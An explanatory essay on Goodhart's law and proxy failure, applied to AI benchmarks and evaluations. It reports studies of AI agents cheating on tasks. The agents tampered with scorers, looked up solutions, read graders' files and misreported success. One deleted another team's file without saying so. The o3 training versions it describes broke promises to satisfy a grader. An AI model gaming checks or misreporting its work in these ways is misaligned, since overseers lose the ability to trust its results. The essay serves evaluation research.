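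Suppose the error again has a variance of 1, but one system in 1,000 exploits a bug that adds 10 points. A system that scores 3 almost certainly doesn't use the bug, so the expected value of its property is still 1.5. A system that scores 10 almost certainly does, because reaching 10 without the bug is far rarer than one in 1,000. The expected value of its property is (10 − 10)/2 = 0, which is average. Picking the system with the highest score would therefore give a worse expected result than picking one that scored 3.

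### Four ways to break the link

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, describe four ways in which optimization can break the relationship between a goal and its proxy:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect proxy also selects for error. A company that trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the best benchmark score will probably have picked a lucky one.
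- *Extremal*: optimization pushes the system into a range where the old relationship no longer holds. Friendlier chatbot answers may be more helpful within the usual range, but a model that maximizes friendliness might produce little except compliments.
- *Causal*: someone changes the proxy in a way that does not affect the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers whose length and quality both depend on how informative they are. Training a model to write longer answers then need not make them better.
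- *Adversarial*: someone with different goals exploits the metric. According to *The Benchmark Trap*, Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Readers who took the scores to describe one model were also wrong about their bearer.

Regressional effects are the easiest to handle. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests Bayesian reasoning, which in the example above means expecting 1.5 from a score of 3. Extremal effects are harder to anticipate, because data from the ordinary range may give no sign of them. Researchers can test for causal effects by changing the proxy and checking whether the goal changes too. No fixed correction works against an adversary, who can respond to it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considered the models it studied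 too weak to manipulate a proxy actively, but leading models can now do so.

### Managers who lose sight of the goal

*Lost in Translation* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2012) reports two experiments on surrogation. The researchers expected managers to replace a vague goal, such as customer satisfaction, with something easier to think about, such as the score on a customer survey used to judge them. They found that managers were most likely to do this when their pay depended on a single measure of the goal, and less likely when it depended on several. One plausible reason is that several measures sometimes disagree, which reminds people that none of them is the goal.

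A manager who raises the survey score to earn a bonus may know that the score is only a proxy, so it can be hard to tell surrogation from self-interest. A later study, *Surrogation*, found that the presence of a measure was enough to cause surrogation, even when it did not affect pay. This is better evidence of confusion, because those managers had no bonus to gain from a higher score.

These experiments were about business managers, so they are only indirect evidence about AI developers. But a team that judges its work by one benchmark is in a similar position. Theodore Kalaitzidis claims that benchmarks can even change the concept they test.

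### Proxy failure without intentions

John and colleagues argue that Goodhart's law and many similar ideas describe a single mechanism, which they call *proxy failure*. When a regulator with a goal uses a proxy to reward or select agents, this creates pressure that pushes the proxy away from the goal. The two diverge unless something counterbalances that pressure. The divergence may be only partial.

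Proxy failure can occur without anyone intending it or being aware of it. In one of the paper's examples, the "regulator" is a population of peahens choosing mates, and the "agents" are peacocks with showy tails. Agents need only have several ways of producing the proxy, some of which serve the goal less well than others. Proxy failure therefore differs from proxy confusion, which requires someone to draw a bad inference.

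The theory is hard to refute as it stands, because if a proxy keeps working under pressure, a defender can always say that something must have counterbalanced the pressure. To make a testable prediction, the defender has to identify the counterbalance in advance.

*Proxy failure and poor measurement practices in psychological science* (Higgins, Gillett and colleagues, 2024), a commentary on the paper, argues that proxy failure contributes to poor measurement. The two faults are distinct, since a psychologist can write a bad questionnaire without any pressure to score well on a metric. But such pressure can also produce an invalid questionnaire. If journals treat a high alpha, the usual statistic for internal consistency, as proof of a good questionnaire, researchers have a reason to write eight nearly identical questions and little reason to do the harder work of validation.

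Higgins and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how easy a proxy is to read and how faithful it is to the goal. A single safety score out of 100, for instance, is easier to read than a page of separate results, but it leaves out more.

### The pressure test

This suggests a *pressure test* for metrics, which checks whether the score still tracks the property when someone or something works to raise the score. The separation test is about whether the two could diverge, while the pressure test is about whether anyone has the motive and the means to make them diverge. For example, a thermometer is reliable when nobody is trying to change its reading, but less so when a child who wants to miss school can warm it on a radiator.

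To apply the test, an evaluator identifies who or what benefits from a higher score and lists the ways to raise the score without improving the property it is meant to measure. The evaluator then checks some high scores against a standard that the pressure to raise scores has not affected.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited how 22 models had passed the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark. The average pass rate was 41.5%, but only 26.1% excluding passes obtained by cheating, so about 37% of the passes were not evidence of the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. Some models had searched the internet for published solutions. The US standards agency NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent uses information it would not have in the realistic setting.

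The lower figure, 26.1%, may understate the models' ability. It measures how often they succeeded without looking up the answer, but a model may look up the answer to a problem it could have solved.

### How often do agents cheat?

In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its tests. One benchmark measures *reward hacking*, which here means cheating to complete ordinary tasks. Across 20 models, the share of runs with cheating ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs.

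Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the benchmark counts tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

The figures show that the pressure test can give different results for different models. Suppose every cheating run passed and half of the honest runs did. For a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs, about 77% of passes would come from cheating, compared with under 2% for a model that cheats in 0.8%. A "task completed" mark would therefore be good evidence that the second model had done the work, but nearly worthless as evidence that the first had.

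Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, which limits what it shows about a model's tendencies. A rate of 0.8% could mean that a model cheats very rarely in every scenario, or that it cheats in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the others. A rate of 62.8% is less ambiguous, because a model has to cheat in at least 16 scenarios to reach it. The rate may also depend partly on capability, since a model that can do the task honestly has less need to cheat.

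The cheating rate could itself become a target. A developer could lower it by training agents to work honestly, or by training them in a way that makes their cheating harder to notice. Gray Swan keeps its test items private to keep them out of training data, but a model may still recognize the kind of test. UK AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its automatic monitor may miss some cases.

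Cawley (2026) quotes a further inference in the title *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, that such cheating points to larger problems where the stakes are higher. This is plausible but needs its own evidence, because higher stakes change a model's incentives and could make it more or less careful. An evaluator could test the inference by repeating the same scenarios with different stakes.

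Records of real use would also help. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. This figure is not directly comparable to Gray Swan's, which covers different behavior.

### Models that aim at the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. If the grader always rewards what the developers want, a model that learned either one will behave the same way and get the same scores.

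*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to separate them. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a capabilities-focused training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other's, these preferences are swapped. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

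| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke it when they said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Giving the leadership the opposite preference was important. If the documents had described only the grader, a model that wanted to please its developers might have assumed they agreed with the grader and changed its behavior for that reason.

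The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model became more likely during training to follow the grader rather than users or the leadership. The results changed much less when the documents set other parties against each other, such as users and the leadership. This is good discriminant evidence that training increased sensitivity to the grader in particular, rather than to any instruction in the documents.

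The trend was stronger on some evaluations than others, and the results cover only coding tasks and tasks much like them. They also do not show how the released o3 behaved, because the versions tested had no safety training.

In its written reasoning, the late version of o3 often acknowledged the conflict between what the grader rewarded and what the developers wanted, then chose what the grader rewarded, so it was not making a manager's mistake of surrogation. A closer comparison is Volkswagen, an example used in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* in Issues in Science and Technology. The company's engineers understood the difference between passing an emissions test and polluting less, and they wrote software that detected the test and changed how the car ran until it was over.

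A high reward during training cannot show that a model shares its developers' aims. Safety tests have the same weakness if the model believes it is being graded, because a model that aims to please graders will try to do well on them.

### Why a proof checker holds up

Proof checkers are a counterexample to the claim in Issues in Science and Technology that all metrics decay under enough pressure. A proof checker such as Lean is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. If thousands of people and models spent years trying to get proofs accepted, they would produce more proofs, and every accepted proof would still be valid unless the checker had a bug.

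A simpler case is the claim that 83 and 97 are factors of 8,051. Anyone can verify it by multiplying the two numbers, no matter who found them or why.

John and colleagues' condition that agents must have several ways of producing the proxy helps explain the difference. A high benchmark score can come from skill, memorized answers or tampering with the grader, and pressure favors whichever is easiest. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so in the earlier arithmetic, pressure cannot increase the error. More generally, a metric can remain valid under pressure if the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the property it is meant to measure.

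Evaluators can sometimes make a metric harder to game without a perfect checker. Keeping questions private makes them harder to memorize. Some of the o3 versions that Højmark and colleagues studied searched for the grader's files and read them. Evaluators can prevent this by storing the files where the agent has no access.

A proof checker accepts a valid proof whether the model discovered it or copied it from a publication, so the number of accepted proofs is a vulnerable measure of mathematical ability. The checker also cannot verify that the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician had in mind. An agent under pressure to prove something difficult could write an easier statement and prove that instead, so somebody still has to read the statement.
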